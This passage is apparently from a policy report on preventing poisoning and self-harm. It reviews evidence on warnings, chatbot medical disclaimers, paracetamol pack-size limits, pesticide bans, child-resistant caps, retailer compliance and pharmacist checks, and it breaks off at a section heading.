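A suicidal crisis seems to fit Mill's exception for people who temporarily can't reflect, and soft paternalism would support delaying someone until the crisis passes, but Mill doesn't draw that conclusion. The entry *John Stuart Mill* in the University of Utah's online archive on the ethics of suicide notes that he defends precautions against criminal poisoning without addressing whether the state may try to prevent suicide. It reports the philosopher Elijah Millgram's suggestion that Mill avoided the subject because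 taking either side would have lost him readers. In any case, people who intend to injure themselves are more likely to benefit from time, company and a way to reach a counsellor than from a warning.

All four people may read the same packet or send the same question. A warning alone is enough for the first, and the second should not have to accept anything more, but the other two need further protection.

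### Five things that have to go right

For a warning to prevent an injury, the person has to notice it, understand it, believe it, remember it when it matters and act on it. Failures at each stage add up quickly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of people get through each stage. The share who end up acting on the warning is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about a third. If a manufacturer used larger print and everybody noticed the warning, the share would still rise only to about 41%.

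When people swallowed a bromide bathing salt despite its label, any of these stages could have failed. They may never have read the label, or may have read it and not believed it.

Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, cite research in which people were significantly less likely to pay attention to a product's warnings if they were familiar with the product. This is a particular problem for medicines that people have taken for years. These people's health or other medicines may have changed, but they have little reason to reread the packet.

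How well people understand a warning depends partly on how much other information they have to take in. Bickmore and colleagues tested spoken warnings from simulated voice assistants, and one participant said that the warning just added more information and made the answer more confusing. Listeners also can't go back over a spoken warning as they could a printed one.

Whether people believe a warning depends on what they already think. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), a survey experiment, participants believed health advice somewhat more when it was attributed to a nurse than to AI. Whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more, especially when the risk was high. This could make mistakes hard to correct, because the correction will often seem counterintuitive to the person making the mistake. The man in Seattle had convinced himself that chloride was the problem,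 so he might have needed an explanation as well as a warning. People also judge the motive behind a warning. One of Bickmore and colleagues' participants took the assistant's disclaimer to mean "Cover Yourself", a company protecting itself from lawsuits.

People have to remember a warning if the danger comes long after they read it. Somebody who reads a chatbot's answer in January may not open the packet until March, and by then they have probably forgotten a caution in the answer's fourth paragraph.

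Finally, the person needs to know what to do. Bickmore and colleagues summarise a review of warnings that try to frighten people. It found that a moderate amount of fear persuades best, but that fear mattered less than showing people that the recommended action works and that they can take it. Adding the number of a poison line to "Harmful if swallowed" gives a frightened parent something to do.

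### How often chatbots add a disclaimer

The label on a bottle of bleach covers the hazards of bleach, but a chatbot's usual disclaimer is only about the chatbot, such as that it isn't a doctor or can make mistakes. The user still has to work out which part of the answer might be wrong and how much that would matter.

Developers have largely stopped their models from giving even this kind of warning in medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions based on common online searches, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, the safety of medicines, mental health, and test results. In early 2025 they put each question three times to models released by five companies between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly said something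 like "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

They also asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images. The share of these answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models.

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later figures are averages across companies that differed widely. Among the 2024 models, one of Google's gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and one of Anthropic's in 2.5%. Sharma and colleagues also tested the models through the interfaces that software developers use, so they would have missed any permanent notice a company displays beside its chat window. Still, the decline is too large for these details to account for it.

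The differences between subjects are more worrying for accidental self-harm, because disclaimers were rarest where a wrong answer could lead most directly to somebody swallowing the wrong thing. Across all the models, the disclaimer rate for answers about the safety of medicines was 2.5%, the lowest of the five areas. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to only 0.3% of these answers, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

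Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. A more accurate model can reasonably express less doubt, but people may stop checking the answers of a model that is usually right, so its remaining errors could be harder to catch.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count advice to see a doctor as a warning, and the results look different if it is counted. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) took 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors and put them to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional. xAI's Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' study, but 89% of its answers in the 2026 study clearly or urgently referred the patient to a professional.

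A referral is probably the more useful of the two, because it gives the person something to do. The models made their referrals more urgent for more serious cases. But most of them gave the majority of low-urgency patients a plain recommendation to see a professional, and people who hear this about every minor symptom may stop listening. Reis and colleagues selected only patients who described undiagnosed symptoms and asked for help, whereas someone who feels well and asks about replacing table salt has no symptom to prompt a referral. The models in both studies are now more than a year old, so current products may behave differently.

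### Whether disclaimers change what people do

The most encouraging result comes from Bickmore and colleagues, who asked 32 people to read scripted questions about medicines to four simulated voice assistants each, making 128 exchanges. Every assistant gave advice that could have been harmful in the circumstances. In half the exchanges, the assistant added that its information was no substitute for medical advice from a doctor. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 exchanges with this disclaimer (about 30%) and in 4 of the 64 without it (about 6%).

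This is a large effect, but the participants were telling a researcher what they would do, and they were using the assistant for the first time. Even with the disclaimer, they didn't choose to contact a professional in 45 of the 64 exchanges. Over the whole experiment, they said they would follow the bad advice 42% of the time.

A larger experiment measured people's decisions directly, though the decisions weren't about health. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult tasks: answering logic questions from a law school admission test and estimating how many beans or sweets were in a jar. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI model's advice, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

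On the logic questions, people without the reminder followed good advice 66% of the time and rejected bad advice 44% of the time. With the reminder, the figures were 71% and 56%. Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, so a ratio of 1 would mean that people couldn't tell the difference. The reminder raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant improvement, but it did not improve the ratio significantly on the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people might learn to ignore the reminder if they saw it every day, as most people would in a chatbot.

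Other studies found that warnings had less effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research on whether users catch an AI system's errors. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, included in the review, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they took its advice. In another experiment in the review, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

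Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain, rashes and heartburn. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% in conversations with a disclaimer, and from 41% to about 88% in those without. The conversations differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer. The study is better evidence on whether people need a disclaimer. Participants trusted inaccurate advice much less than accurate advice, by about two points on a seven-point scale. But 36% agreed that a wrong answer about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate.

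A disclaimer might even make people more trusting. *Always Check Important Information!* (Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) reports three experiments on AI-generated scientific information. A basic disclaimer made no difference, but in one experiment people found the information more credible when the disclaimer described the AI's strengths or its limitations. Some people may take an admission of weakness as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports the same reaction from some respondents in a survey of 52 people. The survey's figures are weak evidence, because people evidently aren't good at reporting how much a warning has affected them. Respondents who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one.

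These results don't show that warnings in chatbot answers are useless, because most of the researchers tested general statements about AI. Blanchard and colleagues found that such statements had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed. Links to sources worked better, probably because they make an answer easier to check. In one study, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI system tended to fail. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct instructions to check the results, although people don't necessarily follow the warnings they like.

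A useful warning for the man in Seattle would have been that sodium bromide is poisonous and does not belong in food. Such a warning is more like a product label than a disclaimer, so the experiments on disclaimers can't settle how well it would work. He would at least not have had to guess which part of the answer was dangerous. None of these experiments recorded what people later took or did at home, so the effect of either kind of warning on injuries is unknown.

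### Before the decision and at the moment of use

A model can warn someone before they have decided anything, when changing course is easy. Once they have bought a diet product, told their family about the new diet and followed it for a month without obvious harm, they have more reasons to dismiss a warning. A model can also fit the warning to the person. If a user mentions that they are already taking a cold remedy, it can tell them to compare the ingredients with those of their painkiller, and it can leave out cautions about pregnancy or driving that don't apply to them.

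This kind of attention makes advice more persuasive, including bad advice. In half of Bickmore and colleagues' exchanges, the assistant repeated the question back correctly before answering, and in the other half it garbled the question. Participants chose to follow the harmful advice 54 times, 33 after a correct repetition and 21 after a garbled one. When the assistant showed that it had understood the question, people were more likely to assume its answer was right. A model that tailors its answers well will therefore be more convincing both when it warns of a danger and when it reassures someone about a danger it has missed.

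A model also has to detect that there is something to warn about, and the question in Seattle may not have revealed it. A manufacturer knows what is in the packet and can print the same warning whatever the buyer asked a chatbot. For a product that is seriously dangerous to almost everybody, a fixed warning is more reliable than one that depends on a model interpreting the conversation correctly.

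The label is also there each time the person opens the packet, which in Seattle could have meant three months of reminders. It reaches people who never asked a model anything, such as a partner who cooks with what is in the cupboard or a visitor looking for a painkiller. If somebody falls ill, an ambulance crew can check the packet to find out what they took, but probably can't open the account that holds the chat.

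A label has to serve every buyer. If the manufacturer lists every possible danger, the result is a long block of small print in which a reader may miss the one line that applies to them. Some people can't read the language, and others pour the product into an unmarked jar and throw the packet away. A label also can't answer questions, so someone who doesn't understand it may well photograph it and ask a chatbot what it means.

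That last habit suggests how the two could support each other. When a user plans to swallow something, a model could ask them to check what the packet says about its intended use, and explain any unclear wording. The user then gets a warning from the manufacturer, who knows the product, and the model helps them understand it and act on it. The effort is small compared with the injury it might prevent, whatever the courts decide about companies that fail to warn.

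Better-worded warnings are unlikely to be enough for someone in a suicidal crisis. The amount of a dangerous product within reach may matter more.

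## Limits on buying: pack sizes, withdrawn products and purchase controls

Means restriction is making a dangerous product harder to obtain or less dangerous, whatever the user intends. A government can limit how much a shop sells at once, require child-resistant caps, or take a product off the market. Smaller packets leave less of the product at home, whether the idea of taking it came from a chatbot, a friend or the person themselves, and they work even if the person never reads the label.

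The obvious objection is that people who really want to hurt themselves will find another way. Some do. But small obstacles can still save lives if many crises are short, if people tend to use whatever is nearby, and if a good share of those who are blocked don't turn to something else. (In the UK and Ireland, anyone in distress can ring the Samaritans free on 116 123.)

### Short crises and nearby products

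Some of the best evidence on how long people consider an overdose before taking it comes from survivors. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) describes interviews with 60 patients at an Oxford hospital who had taken larger overdoses of paracetamol (acetaminophen). Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about it, and a quarter within 15 minutes. Only seven had considered it for more than a week.

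Just over half of the patients already had the tablets at home, mostly for pain relief. More than a third said they chose paracetamol because it was in the house. More than half had bought tablets to harm themselves, including some who already had a supply at home, but nearly a third of these buyers had planned it for less than an hour. Someone who goes out to buy tablets may therefore still be in a very short crisis.

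These patients were survivors at a single hospital, recalling a time of great distress, and people who died may have planned for longer. Of the 58 who replied, 52 also said they would have taken an overdose even if the packs had been smaller, which counts against pack limits. They were probably right, but a smaller pack could still have made the overdose less dangerous.

Hospital records suggest that pack size influences how much people take. Gunnell and colleagues compared about 8,400 paracetamol overdoses treated in England and Ireland between 2002 and 2007. The legal pack sizes differ between the two countries, and in each the number of tablets taken clustered around the local sizes. Many people in a crisis apparently take what the packet holds, without deciding on an amount beforehand.

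Twenty-nine of the same patients had noticed the warning on the pack. It made no difference to 23 of them, and the other six said it had strengthened their decision.

### How many people switch

Substitution means turning to another source, product or method when one is blocked. Suppose a restriction prevents *D* deaths from one product, and a fraction *s* of the people it saves go on to die in another way. The number of lives saved is then

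*D* × (1 − *s*)

If a limit prevents 100 deaths from one product and 30 of those people die by other means, it has saved 70 lives. A researcher who counts only deaths from the restricted product will report 100 lives saved. Total suicides are a better measure, but they also change with unemployment, medical care and other factors, so a real effect on a less common method can go undetected in the total.

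*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies, and found substitution in some places but not in others. In one review of barriers on bridges and cliffs, deaths fell by 86% at the protected sites and rose by 44% at sites nearby. The rise offset only part of the fall, but subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't give the net effect because they start from different baselines. Another review found no statistically significant increase at other sites, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

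The history of household gas is less reassuring. When countries made their domestic gas supply less poisonous, suicides by gas fell in all 13 countries for which reviewers could calculate a rate. Suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, fell in two and did not change in three. Some of those increases might have happened anyway, since the gas supply took years to change and suicide rates were also changing for other reasons, but we can't assume that nobody switched methods.

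For medicines, the best review that Steeg and colleagues examined found no sign that people switched to other methods or substances, either in overall suicide rates or in poisonings with other substances. However, *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, a 2004 study, found that overdoses of a different painkiller increased after Britain restricted paracetamol, though this increase had little or no effect on deaths.

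Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, often because they had no plan registered in advance or did not list the studies they excluded. Almost all the underlying studies were observational, since no government is going to randomly assign which towns may buy painkillers.

### Britain's paracetamol law

In September 1998 the UK government limited how many paracetamol tablets a pharmacy could sell in one pack, and set half that limit for other shops. It did so because overdoses and deaths were common, and because earlier interviews had suggested that many people overdosed on impulse with tablets they had at home. It set similar limits for aspirin so that people would not switch to it.

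*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) estimates how many deaths the law prevented in England and Wales. It uses interrupted time series analysis, which uses the trend before the law to predict how many deaths would have occurred without it, and compares that prediction with the actual number.

The researchers counted deaths in each quarter from 1993 to 2009, which gave them 23 quarters before the law and 45 after it. They included deaths from paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol, where the coroner had recorded suicide or could not determine the person's intention. They then fitted a line with a possible break in it. In simplified form, the number of deaths in quarter *t* is

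*a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *L* + *d* × (*t* − *T*) × *L*

plus random variation. Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the trend before the law. *T* is the date of the law, and *L* is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The value of *c* measures any sudden step up or down when the law came in, and *d* measures any change in the slope afterwards. Without the law, the model predicts *a* + *b* × *t*, so the estimated effect in any later quarter is

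*c* + *d* × (*t* − *T*)

Hawton and colleagues took the value at the middle of the later period as the average. It came to 17 fewer deaths a quarter, and over 45 quarters

17 × 45 = 765

That is the source of the often-quoted figure of 765 deaths prevented over 11 years, a reduction of about 43%. The 95% confidence interval was 9 to 25 deaths a quarter, or very roughly 400 to 1,100 in total. Adding deaths that coroners had ruled accidental raised the estimate to 990.

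Projecting a trend from less than six years of data over the next eleven years is risky, especially if deaths were rising at the start and might have levelled off anyway. Hawton and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation assuming that deaths would not have risen further, and still found a 35% reduction. Adjusting for the fall in other poisonings and in suicides generally made little difference either.

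Manufacturers had begun changing their packs about nine months before the law took effect. When the researchers moved the break in the trend line back to January 1998, deaths still fell significantly over the following years, but the sudden drop disappeared. Without that drop, the fall is harder to attribute to the law, because a gradual decline has many more possible causes than a sudden one that coincides with a new law.

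Evidence on liver damage supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Registrations for a liver transplant after paracetamol poisoning fell by 61% compared with the projected trend. The fall was not statistically significant under the more cautious assumption, and neither was the change in the number of actual transplants. Some later accounts wrongly give 61% as the reduction in transplants, or even in deaths.

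Hospitals in England did not see fewer people with non-fatal paracetamol overdoses after the law limited pack sizes. If the law worked, it did so mostly by making overdoses smaller, as a pack limit should.

### The dispute over other poisonings

Six years earlier, Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, had analysed deaths up to 2004 and reached a more sceptical conclusion. They agreed that paracetamol deaths had dropped, from 8.8 per million people in 1997 to 5.3 in 2004, with a clear step down when the law came in. But they suspected that deaths from poisonings the law was never meant to affect had fallen in the same way.

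To check whether the law had a specific effect on paracetamol deaths, Morgan and colleagues divided the death rate for each of several other causes by the rate for paracetamol. If the law had such an effect, these ratios should have jumped in 1999. The ratios for aspirin and antidepressants did not change significantly. Morgan and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that the law had reduced paracetamol deaths beyond the general decline in drug deaths.

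Two of the sceptics' other comparisons look more favourable to the law. They treated medicines that combine paracetamol with another drug as outside the law. Deaths from these medicines fell less than paracetamol deaths at first, although they fell faster afterwards. Paracetamol deaths also fell sharply in 1999 relative to suicides that didn't involve drugs.

*Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007), a reply printed alongside the study, pointed out that the law had also restricted aspirin, so a fall in aspirin deaths was not evidence against the law and might even support it. Antidepressant deaths could have fallen because doctors had been changing which antidepressants they prescribed. Coroners' records also did not always separate plain paracetamol from the combined medicines. Finding no statistically significant difference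 also does not prove that there was none.

The point about aspirin is convincing, and the one about antidepressants is plausible. But the antidepressant explanation holds only if a separate cause produced a similar decline at about the same time, and Morgan and colleagues thought their data could detect even a fairly small difference. Gunnell also co-authored the 2013 study, so the reply and the long-term estimate don't come from independent teams.

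Some toxicologists go further than Morgan and colleagues and conclude that pack limits did not reduce paracetamol deaths at all, perhaps because people evaded the rules or found them confusing. Studies in Scotland, where the same law applied, found no effect on deaths. The 2013 analysis addresses part of the criticism because it has five more years of data and adjusts directly for other drug poisonings. The law probably saved lives in England and Wales, and several hundred is a reasonable guess, but the evidence does not support a figure as exact as 765.

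### Ireland and Australia

Ireland brought in its own law in October 2001, with pack limits a quarter lower than the UK's and only one pack allowed in each sale. *Pack-size legislation reduces severity of paracetamol overdoses in Ireland* (2006) compared the two years before the change with the two years after and found that overdoses became less severe. However, Gunnell and colleagues found no real difference in typical overdose size between Ireland and England, despite Ireland's smaller packs. People in Ireland had taken tablets from more packs.

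The researchers could not tell why, but Irish shops may have been ignoring the one-pack rule, or households may have been buying paracetamol more often and building up the same stock. In either case, smaller packs bring little benefit unless they also reduce how much paracetamol people have at home.

The effect of Ireland's paracetamol law on deaths is less certain than official statements suggest. In October 2023 the Irish Department of Health's *Minister Butler launches campaign to promote the safe sales of paracetamol* credited the law with reducing deaths and making overdoses less toxic. Caroline Daly, a researcher at Ireland's National Suicide Research Foundation, makes the same claim in *Are tougher regulations on paracetamol availability justified?*, but the three studies she cites for it are all British, and one is the sceptical analysis by Morgan and colleagues. Daly also acknowledges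 that the limits have not made paracetamol overdoses less frequent. She suggests selling paracetamol only in pharmacies, or only to adults, as Denmark does. Countries that sell it only in pharmacies have fewer paracetamol overdoses, but they may also differ from Ireland in other ways.

Australia is the latest country to try smaller packs of paracetamol. From 1 February 2025, it cut the size of supermarket packs by a fifth and put a new limit on the larger packs sold in pharmacies, according to the Pharmaceutical Society of Australia's *Changes to paracetamol scheduling will reduce risk of harm to children*. The national regulator has encouraged, but not required, shops to sell one pack at a time, according to the Australian medical news site InSight+.

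It is too early to know what the Australian change has achieved. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a study of hospital patients in New South Wales published in May 2026, supports smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses. But many patients in the study poisoned themselves more than once. The researchers doubt that pack limits will reduce repeat poisonings, and they want patients to receive more care after leaving hospital.

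They also found that accidental poisonings led to liver injury and death more often than deliberate ones. The accidental cases probably included people who kept taking more because their pain would not go away. Some people in that position might ask a chatbot whether they can exceed the dose on the label. A smaller pack gives them a reason to stop and go back to the shop, where somebody could ask about the pain.

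A pack limit would not have protected the man in Seattle, who could have finished one small packet of bromide and ordered another without suspecting anything was wrong.

### Taking a product off the market

Bans can have much larger effects. In parts of Asia where many families farm, households have often kept highly toxic pesticides within reach, and pesticide poisoning has accounted for a large share of suicides. Several governments responded by banning the most dangerous products.

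Steeg and colleagues gave particular weight to a recent, high-quality review of pesticide bans. In its better studies, suicides by pesticide fell by 28% to 61%, and total suicides fell by 7% to 45%. The total would not be expected to fall if everyone had switched to another method, and some of the studies allowed for trends that began before the bans. Buckley and Gunnell reported that Sri Lanka's total suicide rate halved over ten years as the government banned a small number of pesticides.

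Some substitution occurred. Suicides by another method increased in India, and Taiwan had some increases over the longer term. But most countries saw no general rise in suicides by other methods.

Bans also did better than weaker controls on the same products. A review of 23 pesticide studies found bans more effective than requiring buyers to have a licence. Another review covered five studies of schemes that made pesticides harder to reach without banning them. Only one was large enough to detect an effect, and it found no fall in pesticide poisoning. A licensed farmer still keeps the product at home, where a family member can reach it in a crisis. A ban eventually removes it from the house, and farmers can usually control pests in other ways.

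Paracetamol is different because millions of people rely on it and nobody is seriously proposing to abolish it. For medicines, the nearest equivalent to a ban is often to require a prescription. Australia did this in February 2018 with codeine, an opioid painkiller. AusDoc's *Codeine overdoses halved after OTC ban* reports that codeine overdoses fell by half with no increase in overdoses of stronger opioids, although the country's pharmacy owners had warned that patients would move to stronger drugs. Patients who had used codeine safely had to see a doctor to get it, which takes time and money.

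However, rules for medicines don't cover everything a person might swallow. American regulators removed bromide from over-the-counter medicines, but this did not protect the man in Seattle, because he bought it as a chemical.

### Caps that children can't open

A toddler who finds a bottle of tablets isn't following a plan they might give up, and can't read a warning. The United States began requiring child-resistant packaging for aspirin in 1972 and for most oral prescription medicines in 1974, under the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970. In the standard test, at least 80% of a panel of young children must fail to open the pack, even after an adult has shown them how. A few children will always succeed, so the cap mainly gives an adult time to notice.

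In 1996, Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated how many deaths child-resistant caps on prescription medicines had prevented. He compared the actual death rate among children under five with the rate he would have expected without the caps, allowing for how many medicines people were taking and for the general decline in fatal accidents among young children. The actual rate was about 45% lower, or roughly 460 fewer deaths between 1974 and 1992. In a 2002 study of aspirin, he estimated a reduction of 34%, or about 90 deaths.

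The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that safety caps could make parents less careful. Putting medicine on a high shelf takes effort, and a parent who trusts the cap has less reason to bother. If the parent trusts it too much, the child could end up in more danger than before. Viscusi called this the lulling effect. It could spread to other products, because a family that stops locking the medicine cabinet also leaves bottles with ordinary caps exposed. Some adults also find safety caps so awkward that they leave them off.

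Viscusi found no reduction in aspirin poisonings that he could attribute to the safety caps. Poisonings from other painkillers, many of which did not yet require safety caps, had increased. He attributed about 3,500 extra child poisonings a year to the lulling effect.

Viscusi counted poisonings, whereas Rodgers counted deaths, which are more reliably recorded and matter more. Most poisonings do a child no lasting harm, and the number on record depends partly on how often parents call for help. Rodgers also had many more years of data, although he worked for the agency that enforces the rule. Parents may well have become somewhat more careless, but it is hard to believe that this cancelled out the benefit, and Buckley and Gunnell treat the reduction in fatal childhood poisonings as established. Viscusi's warning is still a good reason to extend caps to similar products at the same time, and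 to make them easy for grandparents with arthritis to close.

### Whether shops obey the limits

A sales limit depends on thousands of shops following it, unlike a cap that the manufacturer builds into every bottle. *Paracetamol availability and recent changes in paracetamol poisoning* (Greene, Dargan and colleagues, 2006) reports how patients in south London who had taken potentially toxic overdoses got the tablets. Of these patients, 46% had got them through a purchase that broke the 1998 rules.

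For *Paracetamol availability in pharmacy and non-pharmacy outlets in Dublin, Ireland*, Ni Mhaolain, Davoren and colleagues (2009) visited 20 pharmacies and 50 other shops and tried to buy more paracetamol than the law allowed in one sale. They repeated the test a year later.

| Type of shop | Sold too much, first test | Sold too much, a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies | 50% | 50% |
| Newsagents and mini-markets | 82% | 52% |
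| Supermarkets | 20% | 10% |

The samples were small and the results are now old, but supermarkets surprisingly obeyed the law far more often than pharmacies, where trained staff oversee sales. Automated tills probably explain part of the difference. A retailer can program a till to refuse any sale that exceeds the limit, even when staff are tired or busy. Ni Mhaolain and colleagues recommended reprogramming the supermarket tills that still allowed such sales.

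Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, advises shops to sell no more than two packs of painkillers at a time. In one test, medical students posing as customers found that 58% of the shops they visited would sell more paracetamol than this guidance recommends. The MHRA's *Multiple sales of analgesic-containing in retail outlets* (2016) reports that the regulator then wrote to the retailers, and most promised to tighten their procedures through staff training, notices and restrictions at the till. A few carried on as before. The MHRA could not take action against them because the two-pack limit isn't legally binding. It can act only when a shop exceeds the legal maximum, which is much higher.

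In the Oxford interviews, ten of the 60 patients had tried to buy more than the recommended amount in one go, and six of them failed. Nine patients mentioned knowing about the limit and getting round it. Gunnell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect shop staff to recognise a customer in distress, so a limit that applies to everyone is more dependable than one that relies on a cashier's judgement.

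So many shops ignored the pack limits that the limits may be a weak policy. Buckley and Gunnell favour the explanation that the policy was sound but poorly enforced. If so, the British results understate what a properly enforced limit could achieve. Ireland's government seems to agree, because its 2023 campaign consisted largely of information packs for shop and pharmacy staff. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by enforcing the limits strictly in one region and comparing deaths there with deaths elsewhere.

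### Selling without a counter

Pack limits date from a time when people bought medicines and chemicals in person. One of the Oxford patients had bought far more paracetamol from an online pharmacy than the guidance recommends. The pharmacy capped its sales only after the patient was in hospital and Gunnell and colleagues had told the MHRA, although the software limit was easy to add.

Online marketplaces are harder to control than a single pharmacy because they host many independent sellers. A seller may be in another country and know only the buyer's address. The seller may list a product as a laboratory or cleaning supply, so that the rules for medicines don't apply and no pharmacist sees the order. It may also be legally unclear whether the marketplace or the seller is responsible for checking. In *Scott v. Amazon*, families of people who died by suicide alleged that Amazon continued to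 sell a dangerous chemical after learning of earlier deaths. If an AI agent places the order, the buyer may not see the product page where a warning would appear.

A marketplace also has advantages over a corner shop. It records each account's orders, so it could apply one limit across all its sellers, and it can remove a listing everywhere within minutes. Delivery also usually takes a day or more. For somebody whose crisis lasts an hour, that delay may protect them better than anything on the product page, and a company that offers to deliver hazardous chemicals within hours removes this protection.

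Some countries require sellers to report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals. Since February 2021, a European Union regulation has required sellers and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. It covers explosives precursors, which are chemicals that people can use to make bombs, and it lets sellers refuse a suspicious sale. Britain's Poisons Act covers listed poisons as well as explosives precursors. Members of the public need a licence to buy the most tightly controlled of them, and since October 2023 online marketplaces have also had reporting duties. In the United States, federal law requires businesses that handle certain chemicals used to make illegal drugs to report orders that involve extraordinary quantities or unusual methods of payment or delivery.

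Lawmakers wrote these duties mainly with criminals in mind. The British Act requires sellers to look out for "illicit" use, and since suicide is not a crime in Britain, a seller might not realise that a customer who seems likely to hurt only himself is worth reporting. A person at risk of self-harm may also place a small, ordinary-looking order, unlike a bomb-maker, who may order an unusually large amount and be evasive about the reason. A report within 24 hours can help the police investigate a plot that takes weeks, but it could easily come too late for someone in a crisis.

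Reporting could work better at preventing self-harm if sellers had to hold a suspicious order until someone had checked it, and if reports went to people trained to check on the buyer's welfare as well as to the police. It would still catch only orders that looked suspicious, and the Seattle man's order probably didn't.

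## Checks by pharmacists and screening questionnaires

In a professional check, a trained person asks the customer questions, compares the answers with any available records, and then decides whether to sell, advise, delay or refuse. The check can reveal that someone buying painkillers has liver disease or took too many tablets that morning, which a till can't detect by counting packets. A shop can automate a purchase limit because the same rule applies to everybody. A trained person can respond differently to a nurse, someone with toothache and a frightened teenager, but only if they ask the right question and get a true answer.

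### What a pharmacist does

In a typical American pharmacy, staff enter a new prescription into the computer and confirm whose it is. Software then checks the medicine against the patient's record for allergies, an unusual dose for the patient's age, a second medicine that does the same job, and others that could interact with the new one. The pharmacist judges whether any alerts matter for this patient, and can hold the prescription and ring the doctor if something looks wrong. Before handing over the bottle, the pharmacist compares its contents with the prescription and offers to discuss the medicine. A 1990 federal law required this screening and offer of advice for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and most states extended the duty to other patients.

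An over-the-counter sale usually starts without a prescription and often without a record. British pharmacy staff learn to ask who the medicine is for, what the symptoms are, how long they have lasted, what the person has already tried, and what other medicines they take. If a customer said that their painkiller wasn't working and asked whether they could take more, staff who asked these questions would soon learn how much the customer had taken and whether they needed a dentist. But most American shops keep such medicines on open shelves, where customers can buy them without meeting a pharmacist. A pharmacist would not have seen the Seattle man's bromide either, because he bought it as a chemical.

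### How often the check happens

Pharmacists rarely hand over the wrong medicine. In *National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies*, Flynn, Barker and Carnahan (2003) sent observers to inspect 4,481 filled prescriptions. They found 77 errors (1.7%) and judged five of them clinically important.

Pharmacists are much less reliable at speaking up about a prescription that a doctor should not have written. For *Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations* (2016), Chicago Tribune reporters tested 255 pharmacies with pairs of prescriptions for medicines that are dangerous to take together, and recorded whether anybody warned them or contacted the doctor. In 52% of the tests, the pharmacy sold both medicines without mentioning the danger. The failure rate was 72% at independent pharmacies, 63% at the CVS chain and 30% at Walgreens. Since pharmacists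 everywhere have similar training, the gap between the two chains suggests that working conditions and company procedures matter a lot.

CVS, Walgreens and Walmart responded by promising better procedures at about 22,000 shops and extra training for 123,000 staff. Illinois tightened its rules on advising patients, and in 2020 it began limiting pharmacy shifts to 12 hours. The Tribune's figures are ten years old, so they aren't evidence of how pharmacies perform today, but they show that a check can be required by law and built into pharmacy software and still not reach the patient.

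Stricter state rules seem to make pharmacists more likely to talk to patients about their medicine. In *Patient Counseling Provided in Community Pharmacies* (2004), Svarstad, Bultman and Mount sent trained shoppers with new prescriptions to 306 pharmacies in eight states. The share who received any spoken information about their medicine ranged from 40% in one state to 94% in another, and was higher in states with stricter rules. Busy pharmacists said less. Other differences between the states may explain part of the gap.

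Over-the-counter advice has had similar problems. In 2013 the British consumer group Which? sent undercover researchers to 122 pharmacies, and its experts judged the advice unsatisfactory in 43% of visits. Undercover visits give a more accurate picture than a survey would, because the staff don't know they are being tested. But researchers usually choose difficult cases for these visits, so the 43% figure doesn't tell us how often ordinary customers get bad advice.

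### Alerts that people learn to ignore

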